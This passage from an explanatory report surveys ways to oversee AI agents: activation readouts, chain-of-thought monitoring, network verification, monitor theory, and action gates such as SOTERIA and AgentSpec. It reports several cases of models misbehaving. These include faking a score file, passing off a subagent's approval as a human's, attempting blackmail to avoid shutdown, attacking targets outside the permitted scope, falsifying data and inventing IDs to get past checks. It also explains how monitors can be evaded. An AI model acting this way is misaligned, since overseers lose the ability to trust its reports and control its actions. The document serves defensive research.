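$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t,$$

where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation in layer $\ell$ at position $t$. To read a new activation, they multiply it by this matrix and apply the model's usual step for scoring words. The result is a ranked list of words that the activation disposes the model to produce, now or later. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, for instance, "halfway" and "done" ranked high, although the model wrote neither.

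Some readings bear directly on dangerous actions. In one audit, Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. "Manipulation" appeared on the list while the model typed the false values. In another, the model had a subagent approve its action and then used the approval as though a person had given it. "Fake" and "fraud" appeared as it wrote the message, and "unsafe" appeared as it took the action.

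The lens also helped show that a clean test record can mislead. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that could try to prevent its own shutdown by blackmailing an executive. It attempted this in none of 180 runs, which by the rule of three suggests a rate below 1.7 percent. The researchers then removed the parts of the activations that correspond to words such as "fake" and "fictional", which made the model less able to recognise the scenario as artificial. After this change, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, or 7 percent. Editing activations could have side effects, but the clean record seems to have depended partly on the model noticing that it was in a test.

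None of this can tell us for certain what an agent will do next week. A reading describes one moment in one run, so at best it can warn us shortly before the action. It also lists concepts without showing how they relate, so "delete" and "backup" could both rank high whether the model was about to delete the backup or was taking care not to. Concepts with no single-word name may not show up clearly, and some lists make no sense to the researchers.

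A harmful habit could also bypass the part of the activations that the lens reads. Anthropic reports that when researchers kept Claude from using that part, it still interacted normally but lost its higher-order abilities. Well-practised behaviour may therefore not need that part, and Gurnee and colleagues decline to claim that monitoring it would be enough.

The lens came closest to prediction with a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code. The lens's lists included "secretly" and "trick" even for ordinary prompts, so a developer might be able to screen for that tendency before release. But an agent that mistakes a live volume for a test copy has no hidden intention to find. The lens also requires access to the model's parameters, so outsiders can use it on open models, as the tutorial *J-Space* does, but not on commercial models they reach only over a network.

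### Reasoning the model writes before it acts

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Anyone with access to this text can read it without special tools, but it may not reflect what drives the model's behaviour. Researchers test this by adding a hint to a question and, when the hint influences the answer, checking whether the written reasoning mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 result in which reasoning models mentioned the hint in less than 20 percent of the cases where they had relied on it. According to research that *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews, reasoning models are still substantially more faithful than other models, although reasoning that looks faithful can omit the one factor a monitor needs to know about.

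According to work summarised in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), a model's written reasoning tends to be more trustworthy when the model can't do the task without it. On easier tasks, a model may keep writing long after it has settled on an answer. This is a problem for overseeing agents, because many destructive actions are easy, such as deleting a volume with one short command.

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, meaning a second model could infer less from it about what Astra had done. Most of the gap came from shorter and less informative reasoning, and it narrowed when Astra wrote more. But in a test involving destructive actions, Astra remained harder to monitor even at equal length. The researchers had introduced something that shifted Astra's choices, and Astra justified those choices on other grounds in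 its reasoning. Astra could also complete many more tasks without writing any reasoning.

OpenAI released Astra anyway, because its tests showed the model respecting security and safety restrictions more often than its predecessor. OpenAI also found Astra's misbehaviour easier to detect from actions alone. But in its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that auditing methods need to go beyond reading a model's chain of thought.

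Safety experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) expect the problem to get worse. Astra uses looped Transformers, which send activations through the same layers several times before producing a word. The experts fear that other companies will extend this approach until people can't read the reasoning steps at all. OpenAI is fairly confident that Astra's architecture did not cause its greater control over what it writes. One possible response is to compare the text with the computation behind it. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a method related to the Jacobian lens to find where the text and the computation differ.

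Even when a model's reasoning is accurate, it doesn't reliably predict what the model does next. In a subset of the UK institute's runs, Astra discussed the permitted scope in its reasoning every time, yet it often went on to attack targets outside it.

### Explanations after the fact

When a user asks an agent why it deleted something, the harness adds the question to the transcript and the model generates an answer, just as it generated the deletion command. The model has no record of what caused the deletion. A different model that had deleted nothing could have written the PocketOS "confession" after reading the same transcript.

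A model's explanation may still be correct, because the model can draw on its activations from earlier in the same text. Gurnee and colleagues found that a model can report some of what those activations contain. But much of its processing never takes a form it can report. For instance, a model may break lines at the right width because its activations track the number of characters, even though that number is not among the concepts it can report.

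Training can make these accounts more honest. Gurnee and colleagues gave a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, transcripts in which an agent had invented a software bug, and asked it for a progress summary. Their training method lowered the average dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. People can check such a summary against logs of what the agent did, but the logs don't record its reasons. Apollo found that Astra, a current model, sometimes repeated false claims when questioned about data it had falsified, though it falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs.

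### What a proof can cover

A test checks some inputs, whereas a proof covers every input in a defined range. To verify a neural network, researchers write a condition on its inputs and a condition on its outputs. A program then tries to prove that every permitted input gives a permitted output, or to find a counterexample.

This is possible because many networks consist of simple pieces. A common one is the ReLU, which outputs $\max(0,x)$: it passes a positive number through unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Take a tiny network with one input $x$ between 0 and 1 and the output

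$$y = 1 - \max(0,\,x-0.5) - \max(0,\,0.5-x).$$

Two short calculations prove that $y$ never falls below 0.5 for any of the infinitely many possible inputs. If $x$ is at least 0.5, the second ReLU gives zero and $y = 1.5 - x$, which is at least 0.5. If $x$ is less than 0.5, the first ReLU gives zero and $y = 0.5 + x$, which is also at least 0.5.

The number of cases can double with each ReLU, so a network with 300 ReLUs could have $2^{300}$ cases. Katz and colleagues found a way to avoid most of them in *Reluplex* (2017). Their solver handles the linear equations first and temporarily allows a ReLU's output not to match its input. It then fixes the mismatches and, as *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains, splits a ReLU into two cases only when it has to.

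They tested it on networks for ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and could analyse networks ten times larger than earlier methods. *DeepSafe* (2017) describes the procedure as sound and complete, meaning that its proofs are valid and that it can in principle settle every question of this kind.

The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs and about 13,000 parameters. Researchers now attempt to verify much larger networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists benchmarks that include an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The network's design also matters. Another benchmark consists of two vision transformers, which are related in design to language models. They have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters because the researchers who proposed the benchmark cut down the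 layers to make verification feasible. The property to be verified is also narrow: the classification must stay the same when each pixel changes by at most 1/255.

Proof is more realistic for small learned policies. The competition includes networks that choose the quality of a video stream or estimate the size of a database result, and the properties to prove include a limit on prediction error. It is harder to prove how a whole system will behave over time. One benchmark covers the stability of a drone's controller, but its network has only 275 parameters, and another small network stands in for the physics of flight. Saxena and colleagues point out that proofs about operating systems face the same problem, because they need a model of the system, which is hard to build and only approximates the real one.

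### Why "never delete data the user needs" is not such a property

If $f$ is the network, $X$ the set of permitted inputs and $Y$ the set of permitted outputs, a verifier proves that

$$f(x) \in Y \quad \text{for every } x \in X.$$

Someone must therefore be able to tell from the input and output alone whether a case is acceptable. Suppose two users with identical disks send an agent the same request, "free up disk space", so the model receives the same input and proposes to delete `old-vm` both times. One user abandoned those disk images years ago, but the other needs them for a court case and has never mentioned it. The deletion is acceptable for the first user and disastrous for the second. Because the input and output are the same, no choice of $Y$ separates the two cases.

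The effect of a command also depends on things outside the model. Deleting a folder called `build` is harmless if the next software build will recreate it, but elsewhere it may hold the only copy of a thesis. An agent also acts in a loop, so each command changes its next input. A proof about the final result would have to cover the model, the file system and every service the agent can reach.

A developer could state a narrower property, for example that the output never contains the deletion command `rm`. This property would not protect the data, because an agent can also delete files with a short script, or a whole volume through a web request. It would also be very hard to prove, because a language model with 100 billion parameters would be more than 700 times the size of the largest network in the 2026 competition. But an ordinary program can search each proposed command for `rm` before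 the command runs, whatever the model's size.

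## What can a fixed limit guarantee?

A guarantee about a fixed limit covers every sequence of actions the model could propose, so it doesn't depend on predicting what the model will do. Computer scientists worked out much of the theory for untrusted programs long before agents existed. A monitor can enforce some rules exactly, but there are others that no monitor can enforce.

### The reference monitor

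A reference monitor stands between a program and the things it could damage, and checks each access before it happens. An operating system does this when it checks permissions as a program opens a file, and an agent's gate has the same job. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) names two conditions for a monitor to work. Every relevant step must reach the monitor (complete mediation), and the program must not be able to alter the monitor's rules or records. In an example from *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003), a program has direct access to a hardware device, so the monitor can't intercept that access. The agents that attacked Hugging Face found routes that OpenAI's barriers did not close, and no theorem about monitors protects against such routes.

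Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) listed two relevant design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*: complete mediation, and denying access by default and granting it only by explicit permission. Suppose a rule set blocks `rm` and allows everything else. If its author forgot that `find` can also delete files, the agent can still delete them. This error is a miss, a dangerous action let through. If the rule set instead allows only `du` and `ls`, a forgotten command leads to a false block, a harmless action stopped. Users notice false blocks quickly because their work stops, but they may not notice a miss until the data is gone.

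Saltzer and Schroeder also argued for least privilege, which gives each program only the access its task requires. PocketOS's token violated this principle. Schneider adds that the terms an operating system uses are often too coarse to express least privilege. An operating system can let an assistant run a payment program or forbid it, but a limit of 500 a day must refer to amounts and recipients, which exist only inside the application.

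Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, found that least privilege had become a staple of security practice while complete mediation had "failed to thrive". This is a problem for operators of agents because every guarantee in the theory assumes complete mediation.

### Why a monitor can enforce only safety properties

Schneider asked which policies a monitor can enforce by watching a program step by step and stopping it just before a breach. The monitor has a record of the program's actions so far, but no information about what the program will do next or would have done in other circumstances. It can therefore reject a run only after a finite number of steps, and only when no later step could make the run comply with the policy.

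Computer scientists call a policy of this kind a safety property: a requirement whose breach always shows at some definite step, such as "never spend more than 500 a day". Let $P$ be the set of acceptable runs, and let $x_{\le n}$ be the first $n$ actions of a run $x$. Then $P$ is a safety property if, for every run $x$ outside $P$,

$$\exists n\;\forall y:\; x_{\le n}\,y \notin P.$$

In other words, every unacceptable run has a beginning that no continuation $y$ can make acceptable. Schneider proved that no monitor of this kind can enforce a policy that is not a safety property.

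One of his examples is a rule that a program must not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs two states. It starts in "no file read", where it allows everything. When the program reads a file, the monitor moves permanently to "file read", where it allows everything except sending. A program that reads a file and then sends a message commits a cumulative violation, a forbidden result produced by steps that are each permitted on their own. A gate that checks each action in isolation can't catch such a violation, because it has no record of earlier actions.

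Some information leaks are impossible for any such monitor to detect. Suppose an agent has read a confidential bid and then emails a competitor, "See you at three." If the agent would have written "four" had the bid been lower, the message reveals something about the bid. But the monitor observes only one run, and nothing in that run shows what the agent would have written if the bid had been different. An operator can still prevent the leak with a stricter rule, such as blocking all emails after the agent reads the bid, but this also blocks innocent messages.

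Promises about the future cause a different problem. If a seller must eventually serve every customer who pays, the seller never definitely breaks the rule, because it could always serve the customer later. After the seller takes payment, a monitor can forbid it to do anything except serve the customer, but can't prevent it from stopping altogether.

A monitor that can only halt the scheduler cannot enforce every safety property. Saxena and colleagues' limit, under which no ready task may wait more than 100 milliseconds, is a safety property because a breach shows as soon as that time has passed. Schneider points out that stopping a program does not stop the clock, so the monitor could detect a breach but not prevent it. To enforce the limit, it would need to be able to do more, such as give the processor to the waiting task.

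Safety properties are easy to combine. If several monitors run together, a program can do only what all of them allow, so people can write and test one rule at a time. A monitor can enforce any of these policies by blocking everything, but that would be useless, so a good definition of enforcement has to exclude it.

### What a monitor gains by holding actions back

Ligatti and colleagues therefore require a monitor to be sound, so that its output always obeys the policy, and transparent, so that it doesn't change the meaning of a run that was already acceptable. They also let monitors do more than stop a program. One kind of monitor, the edit automaton, can suppress an action or insert one that the program did not request.

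They illustrate this with a market where a customer who takes $n$ apples must pay for $n$ apples, in either order. Taking the apples breaks the policy only until the customer pays, so the policy is not a safety property. An edit automaton can still enforce it by holding back the first half of the transaction until the second arrives, then releasing both together. Databases handle transactions in much the same way. For programs that eventually end, an edit automaton can enforce any policy whose breach a computer can recognise in the finished run, because it can withhold all actions until those so far satisfy the policy.

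Ligatti, Bauer and Walker's 2005 paper *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* extended the analysis to programs that may run forever. It showed that edit automata can enforce policies under which an endless run is acceptable exactly when it keeps returning to an acceptable point. An endless series of complete transactions is one such run.

A monitor that withholds an action has to pretend to the program that the action has happened, which isn't always possible. According to the 2005 paper, a monitor can't pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, and then decide against sending it. This problem comes up constantly with agents because they use the result of one action to choose the next. If a monitor withholds `du` from the disk-space agent, the model has no folder sizes to work with. Ligatti and colleagues showed in 2003 that edit automata, too, can enforce only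 safety properties if the program may do anything in any order and the monitor must pass on each action of an acceptable run before the next one arrives.

Holding back works better when an agent can work on a copy. It can edit a copy of a project folder, see the results at once, and leave the original unchanged until somebody accepts the edits. This isn't possible with a bank transfer that has already reached its recipient.

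### A payments assistant

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, applies this theory to agents. The main example is an assistant that sends emails and transfers money for a user, under three policies:

- The assistant never transfers more than a fixed cap to any one recipient in a day.
- After the user revokes its access, it sends nothing further.
- It never emails personal data to a recipient who is not on an approved list.

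For the cap, the gate keeps a counter $s_{k,w}$ for each recipient $k$ and day $w$. It allows a transfer of $v$ only if

$$s_{k,w} + v \le c,$$

where $c$ is the cap, and then adds $v$ to the counter. Suppose the cap is 500 and the agent proposes three transfers to the same recipient on the same day.

| Proposed transfer | Counter before | Sum to compare with 500 | Decision | Counter after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
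| 200 | 0 | 200 | Allow | 200 |
| 250 | 200 | 450 | Allow | 450 |
| 100 | 450 | 550 | Block | 450 |

All three transfers would pass a rule that limits each transfer to 300, so without the counter the agent could exceed the limit on the total. The blocked transfer does not count towards the total, so the agent could still send 50.

However, the guarantee covers only what the rule limits. An agent under this cap can still pay 500 each to 20 recipients, for a total of 10,000, unless the operator adds a counter for all transfers together. If a company runs ten copies of the assistant, each with its own gate and counters, one recipient could receive 5,000 in a day. The date also has to come from a trusted clock, because an agent that supplied the date could reset the daily limit after every transfer.

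Revocation needs even less memory. The gate stores one bit, sets it when the user revokes access, and from then on blocks everything the assistant tries to send. Yue's orders to stop reached her email agent only as text for the model to interpret. With a similar bit, a gate that covered deletions would have blocked the next one.

Half of the rule on personal data is just as simple, since the gate can look up the recipient in a list. The other half, whether the email contains personal data, depends on what the email means. A pattern search can find card numbers, but it would miss "the tenant in 4B has started dialysis" and might block an email because an order number looks like a phone number. A person or a model has to judge the content, and either can make mistakes. Ray treats this judgment as a bit that the gate receives from outside, so the exact guarantee holds only if the bit is right.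 It separately calculates how misses trade off against false blocks when the bit may be wrong. An operator who wants certainty can forbid all email to unapproved recipients. A gate can enforce this exactly, but it will also block harmless replies to new customers.

### Exactly which rules a gate can enforce

Ray's first theorem gives the boundary for a deterministic gate, one that always makes the same decision given the same history and information. Let $P$ be a policy that allows at least one run, and let $\mathrm{Good}(P)$ be the set of finite action sequences that have not yet irreparably broken it. Let $\mathcal{T}$ be the tests the gate may perform on data, such as comparing a sum with a cap, and $\Pi$ the yes-or-no answers it receives from outside. A register automaton is a simple machine with a fixed number of states, plus registers and counters that store data. The class $\mathrm{RA}[\mathcal{T};\Pi]$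 contains every policy $P$ for which a register automaton can recognise $\mathrm{Good}(P)$.

A gate of this kind can enforce $P$, soundly and transparently, if and only if

$$P \text{ is a safety property} \quad\text{and}\quad P \in \mathrm{RA}[\mathcal{T};\Pi].$$

So any breach must be evident at a definite step, and the gate must be able to recognise that step from its own records and the information it receives from others.

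To prove that these conditions are enough, Ray constructs the gate. It runs the automaton alongside the agent and blocks exactly those actions that would take the automaton into a bad state, as in the payments table. To prove that $P$ must be a safety property, suppose it is not. Then there is an unacceptable run whose every beginning could still continue into an acceptable run. A transparent gate has to allow each step, because the agent might still complete an acceptable run. The gate therefore allows the whole unacceptable run, so it is not sound.

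The rule "every payment is eventually confirmed" is an example of the problem. When the agent proposes a payment, the gate has to decide immediately. If it blocks the payment, it may stop an agent that would have followed the rule. If it allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and the gate can't take the money back. An edit automaton would hold the payment until the confirmation arrived, but this gate must allow or refuse each action when it is proposed. Ray shows that letting the gate replace actions or decide at random doesn't help.

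An operator can approximate the intended rule with a safety property. The property can require confirmation before payment, or it can block any new payment while an earlier one is unconfirmed. The second option keeps the original order, with payment before confirmation, and leaves at most one payment unconfirmed at a time. Both differ from the rule the operator first wanted, and somebody has to decide whether the difference matters.

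The theorem also assumes that a blocked action has no effect, and Ray acknowledges that this ignores delays, retries and changes in the agent's later behaviour. Retries do not weaken the guarantee, because the gate checks them too. But a block can leave a job half done. If an agent deletes a booking from one table and the gate then stops it from writing the booking to another, the customer loses the booking even though the gate applied its rules correctly. The operator would need a rule that covers both steps together.

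### Can a tool tell whether a rule will ever fire?

A gate can enforce a rule set perfectly and still be useless. For example, a spending cap might apply only to accounts from which the assistant can't transfer money anyway. The cap would never block anything, and its author might see no blocked transfers in the logs and assume it was working. Ray's third result concerns when a tool that checks rule sets for this mistake can exist.

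If rules may use two counters that go up and down and can be tested for zero, the question is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer for every rule set. The proof uses the fact that two such counters are enough to imitate any computer program. Ray builds a rule set in which each action of the agent carries out one instruction of the imitated program, and the forbidden state is the program's end. The agent can then reach the forbidden state if and only if the program eventually stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program stops, which is known as the halting problem. A gate could still enforce any of these rule sets one action at a time, because only the question about all possible futures is undecidable.

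For a more restricted class of rules, Ray proves that an algorithm does exist. The counters may only increase. Each rule may compare a counter with a fixed number but not with another counter, and where the gate keeps separate counters for each recipient, those for one recipient may not affect another's. Two simplifications then make the search finite. If the largest number a counter is compared with is $C$, all values above $C$ have the same consequences, so the tool can replace a value $n$ by

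$$\min(n,\,C+1).$$

If the cap is 500 and amounts are whole numbers, this leaves 502 values, from 0 to 501. Recipients don't affect each other, so if a breach is possible, it is possible with a single recipient, and the tool needs to examine only one. For the payments cap, it would find a sequence such as 200, 250 and 100, which shows that the rule can fire.

The problem is in the complexity class PSPACE. The search needs memory that grows at most polynomially with the length of the rule set, although the time may grow exponentially. Running the gate takes much less computation, because each action requires only a few lookups and comparisons.

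Many everyday limits fit the restrictions, including rate limits, requiring a login before access, and the rules on spending and revocation above. A daily cap fits because each day gets a new counter, so no counter ever goes down. A rule that total refunds may never exceed total payments does not fit, because it compares two counters. A tool might still be able to analyse that rule, but Ray's proof doesn't guarantee it.

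These are proofs on paper, and little work has built on them yet. Ray supplies a program that compares the full and simplified counters for caps up to three and tests other parts of the argument on sequences of up to five actions. He describes it as a regression check, not a mechanised proof. The undecidability argument uses a well-established technique. The claim about the restricted class is newer, and a developer who relied on it would want an independent check.

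### Limits on effects instead of program text

Agents can write programs as well as run them. A gate could read a script before it runs to check whether it will delete a backup, but Rice's theorem (1953) rules out a perfect check. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behavior has a given property, unless the property holds for all programs or for none.

No checker can tell, for every script, whether it would ever delete the backup, again because of the halting problem. For any program $M$ that only performs calculations, we can write a script that runs $M$ and then deletes the backup. This script deletes the backup if and only if $M$ finishes. A checker that worked for every script could therefore tell whether any such $M$ finishes, which is impossible.

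Checks of program text can still be useful despite the theorem. A checker can reject every script that it can't show to be harmless, though it will then block some harmless ones too. Because real computers have finite memory, a checker could in principle examine every state a script might reach, but there are far too many states for this to help. In practice, an agent can get past a text search for `rm` with a simple script that assembles the word from two separate letters.

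Checking the effect is easier. However the script is written, an ordinary program can delete a file only by sending a request to the operating system. The operating system can check that request against a rule that nothing in `backup-2024` may be deleted, without working out what the rest of the script will do. In a related theoretical finding, Ligatti and colleagues (2005) report that monitors with access to a program's text can enforce strictly more policies than analysis of the text alone can.

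Whoever writes a limit still has to list every way the effect can happen. Schneider warns that a rule against sending messages works only if it covers every way of sending one, including ways hidden deep inside the program. Similarly, a rule to protect a backup from deletion must also stop the agent from overwriting it with zeros or reformatting the disk. The limit also has to apply where the effect occurs. At PocketOS, a local rule about deleting files would not have applied, because the deletion happened at Railway.

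### Shields for learned policies

When a gate blocks a payment, the money stays where it is. But many learned policies control an environment that keeps changing even if they do nothing, so blocking one action may come too late. As Ray explains, a shield is a gate for a learned policy that controls such an environment. Alshiekh and colleagues applied the idea to reinforcement learning in 2018. Their shield overrides any action the policy chooses that could make a breach unavoidable.

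Suppose a learned controller decides every second whether a server should keep accepting jobs into a queue with room for 10. Up to three jobs arrive each second, and an order to stop accepting them takes effect one second late. For simplicity, assume that no jobs leave the queue. With four jobs in the queue, the controller can safely keep accepting. At worst, three jobs arrive during the next second, the shield then orders a stop, and three more arrive before the stop takes effect, which brings the total to 10. With five jobs, the same choice could lead to 11. The shield therefore has to order a stop at five jobs, when the queue is only half full.

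Designers find this threshold by working backwards from the forbidden states. They add every state from which the environment could force a breach whatever the controller does, and repeat until there are none left to add. The shield then keeps the system out of all these states. The calculation uses only the queue, the delay and the arrival rate, so it doesn't matter how the policy was trained or how large its network is.

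The calculation holds only if those figures are correct. If four jobs can arrive in a second, the controller may keep accepting jobs with four in the queue, reach eight, and end up with 12 before the stop takes effect. The queue then overflows even though the shield worked as designed. Ray notes that such shields assume a finite model of the environment and a state that the shield can check without error. Later researchers added probabilities to the model, which allows for random events but requires reasonable estimates of how likely they are.

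An engineer can measure arrivals at a queue and leave a margin, but nobody has a finite model of everything an agent with a shell can reach. The payments cap doesn't need such a model, because only a transfer that the gate has allowed can change the counter.

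## How are rules on actions enforced, and how well do they work?

Customer service is convenient for testing gates on agents, because companies have already written down much of what their staff may do. In the benchmark τ²-bench, an agent answers simulated airline passengers and shop customers. It can look up and change records in a database, and its prompt contains the company's policy. Several of the airline tools don't check that policy. The cancellation tool, for example, will cancel any reservation that exists, so an agent that misapplies the policy gets no error message.

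Reddy, Challaram and Basu found in *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) that when gpt-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model, failed in the airline tasks, 78 percent of the failures left the database in a wrong state without any tool reporting an error.

### The path of one call

Suppose a passenger asks the agent to cancel a reservation and claims to have booked it this morning, when the booking is in fact three days old. In Reddy and colleagues' design, the call takes this route:

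1. The model outputs a structured call, which names the tool `cancel_reservation` and gives the reservation number as an argument.
2. A dispatcher, an ordinary program between the agent and its tools, intercepts the call before the tool's code runs.
3. The gate looks up the reservation in the airline's database. It takes the booking time, fare and insurance from there and ignores what the passenger or the agent has claimed.
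4. The gate evaluates its rule against those records.
5. If the call complies, the tool runs as usual. If it doesn't, the tool never runs, and the dispatcher returns a message with the reason in place of the tool's result.
6. The model reads that message and proposes its next step.

The airline's cancellation rule is simple enough to write as a formula. As He, Desai and colleagues (2026) encode it in *SOTERIA*, a cancellation requires

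$$\text{no flight flown} \;\wedge\; (\text{booked} \le 24\text{ h ago} \;\vee\; \text{airline cancelled} \;\vee\; \text{business class} \;\vee\; \text{insured}).$$

For an uninsured economy passenger with a 72-hour-old booking, every condition in the brackets is false, so the gate blocks the call. In a similar task from the benchmark, a user gives false information to get a forbidden cancellation. Agents with the gates handled it correctly in all 16 runs, while agents without them did so in at most one of 16.

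Reddy and colleagues' dispatcher lets a call through if a gate's own code crashes, so that a bug in a gate can't stop legitimate work. This exception weakens the guarantee. An operator who wants to protect something irreplaceable would block the call instead, in line with Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of denying access by default.

### A rule in AgentSpec

Those gates are short Python programs written for one airline. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, designed a small language for writing such rules for any agent. One of their examples concerns a user who regularly sends money to relatives:

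```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger
    Transfer
check
    !is_to_family_member
enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

The rule is triggered when the agent is about to make a transfer. The exclamation mark means "not", so the condition holds when the recipient is not a family member. The agent must then pause and ask the user. A transfer of 100 dollars to the user's son Bob goes through without approval, while a transfer to a new colleague who is also called Bob has to wait for it. Anyone can read this rule, but it depends on the function `is_to_family_member`, which somebody still has to program, for instance with a list of account numbers.

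AgentSpec evaluates its rules before each action, after each result, and when the agent finishes. Besides asking the user, a rule can stop the agent, run a predefined action, or prompt the model to reconsider. The last response is not a limit, because the model still makes the decision.

Wang and colleagues tested the rules on a household robot, a self-driving system and a coding agent. The robot received hazardous instructions, such as pouring water onto a laptop. Without rules it carried out up to 79 percent of them in some hazard categories, and with rules it carried out none. The self-driving system complied with the rules in every run of eight scenarios in which it had previously broken traffic laws or got stuck. Evaluating the rules took a few milliseconds, while a run of the coding agent took 25 seconds on average.

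The third test used a coding agent. The paper reports that AgentSpec prevented over 90 percent of unsafe executions. The researchers gave the agent 750 risky instructions, and it tried to run Python code in 422 cases, but the rules flagged only 333 of these programs, or 79 percent. The higher figure seems to leave out two categories in which the agent ran code but had not written the flaw it was asked for. The rules caught only 3 of 25 programs with side-channel vulnerabilities, which leak secrets indirectly, for example through how long a program takes to run.

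A flag in this test only paused the program. Wang and colleagues then inspected the flagged programs, judged 58 of them harmless and let them run, so about one flag in six was a false alarm.

### When a block rescues the task

Safety rules made the agent more useful in the airline tasks. Reddy and colleagues used four gates, which checked whether a reservation could be cancelled, whether a baggage change matched the passenger's allowance, whether a call would change the number of passengers, and whether the agent had read a record before changing it. Over 50 tasks with five runs each, gpt-4o-mini succeeded in 74 of 250 runs without the gates (29.6 percent) and 105 with them (42.0 percent). A repeat with 15 new runs per task gave almost the same gain. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, improved from 61.2 to 71.6 percent with the gates, but they did not repeat that test.

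The gain arises because the benchmark scores a run by comparing the final database with the correct one. If the passenger has no right to cancel, the correct database still contains the reservation, so a gate that blocks the cancellation preserves the right outcome even if the agent achieves nothing else. Accordingly, most of the improvement came from the 26 tasks in which a gate blocked something, where success rose from 13.8 to 33.1 percent. The change in the other tasks could be due to chance.

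The gates also made the agent more consistent. It solved 8 percent of the tasks in every one of five runs without them, and 26 percent with them. A company that runs each request once would care more about this than about the average.

But some of the four gates worked better than others. The researchers compared each blocked call with the correct solution to the task. The cancellation gate was right to block all 161 of the calls it stopped, but 40 of the 42 calls that the baggage gate blocked were legitimate. In a test with five candidate gates, success fell only when the researchers removed the cancellation gate. A deterministic gate repeats its mistake every time the same situation arises, so an operator has to check each gate separately.

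The message that the agent receives after a block may also have helped, because it explains what was wrong. Reddy and colleagues did not test a gate that gives no reason, or a prompt that states the same rules more forcefully. A better prompt could not have helped in the case of the lying passenger, because the model knew the rule but had the wrong facts.

### Safe actions and unfinished tasks

Blocking an action doesn't show the agent how to do the job properly. In one airline task, the agent kept triggering the same check and failed all five times. Dantas and colleagues, who reviewed 38 studies, treat this as the central problem with enforcement: a system can block unsafe actions and still complete very few tasks safely.

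The main evidence comes from a single study. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open models on the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. In the strictest setup, the model that proposed each tool call also checked it against the policy in a separate step. According to the abstract, this check intercepted up to 94 percent of non-compliant actions. In most settings, however, the agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both correctly and without a violation. Agents that had been blocked at least once went on to succeed in at most 21 percent of cases, and almost never in the harder retail tasks.

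In many of the violations, agents made up a user ID to get past a policy that required them to verify the customer's identity before changing anything. Dantas and colleagues conclude that a blocked agent often looks for another way to reach the same goal, and that the alternative may also be unsafe.

They also suggest that this might happen because a model has seen few examples in training of what to do after a refusal. It would then make more mistakes there, and each mistake would lead to an even less familiar situation. In the theory of imitation learning, a model that errs with probability $\varepsilon$ per step in familiar situations makes on the order of $T\varepsilon$ mistakes over $T$ steps. If its errors lead it into unfamiliar situations, the number can grow as fast as $T^2\varepsilon$. This explanation is a hypothesis that none of the 38 studies tested.

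The study is weak evidence against rule gates, however, because it didn't use one. Its checker was a language model, and after three rejected attempts in one turn the system carried out the last proposal anyway, so an agent could get a forbidden action through by persisting. It is also unclear what the 94 percent measures. The introduction to Sah and colleagues' paper describes it as the share of episodes in which the checker intercepted something. If so, it is little help in estimating how many violations the checker missed. Dantas and colleagues give the finding their lowest grade for certainty, which means further studies would probably find substantially different figures.

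A rule gate could have caught many of the invented IDs with a simple lookup. One such rule, from He and colleagues, requires the reservation number in a cancellation to match a reservation the agent has already looked up. But rejecting an invented number doesn't give the agent a way to finish the job.

### Verifying a plan before the first call

SOTERIA, a system built by He and colleagues, tries to solve this by setting out in advance what the agent may do. Before the agent makes any call, its model must write a plan as a small program. Each step makes at most one call, then branches on what the agent has learned. A plan for a cancellation might look up the reservation, calculate the hours since booking, cancel if that is 24 or less, and refuse otherwise.

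An automated verifier then examines every path through the plan. It checks that each call's inputs meet the tool's requirements, that the plan can't get stuck, and that no path breaks a policy rule. The cancellation plan above fails the last check because it doesn't determine whether the passenger has already flown. The verifier sends its diagnosis back to the model, which can revise the plan up to eight times. The verifier can examine every path because the plans are short and contain no loops. In the airline tasks, half the plans had eight steps or fewer when the model could reuse ready-made parts for standard procedures.

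The agent doesn't have to follow the plan exactly. A gate checks each call against the record of earlier calls and blocks any that would break a rule. The plan then shows the agent which steps it can still take. If the model never produces a fully verified plan, the agent works from the best attempt, and the gate still checks each call.

He and colleagues compared SOTERIA with an unguarded agent and three other guards, including AgentSpec. They tested four models on 207 tasks from τ²-bench's airline and retail sets and from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks involving files, documents and terminals. A run succeeded only if the agent completed the task and broke no rule. Averaged over the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, agents succeeded in 46.9 percent of tasks with SOTERIA and 27.5 percent with the best alternative for each combination, a reported 1.7-fold difference. Agents guarded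 by SOTERIA broke no rules, while those using any of the alternatives broke rules in at least 7 percent of tasks on every benchmark.

Much of that factor comes from counting a task as a success only if the agent completed it without violations. When all completed tasks count, the unguarded agents average 37.6 percent, and SOTERIA's advantage over them shrinks to a factor of about 1.25. SOTERIA's lead over AgentSpec is uncertain. In five repeated runs of the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, where SOTERIA could revise its plans only three times, SOTERIA averaged 50.8 percent and AgentSpec 48.0 percent, and the confidence intervals overlap.

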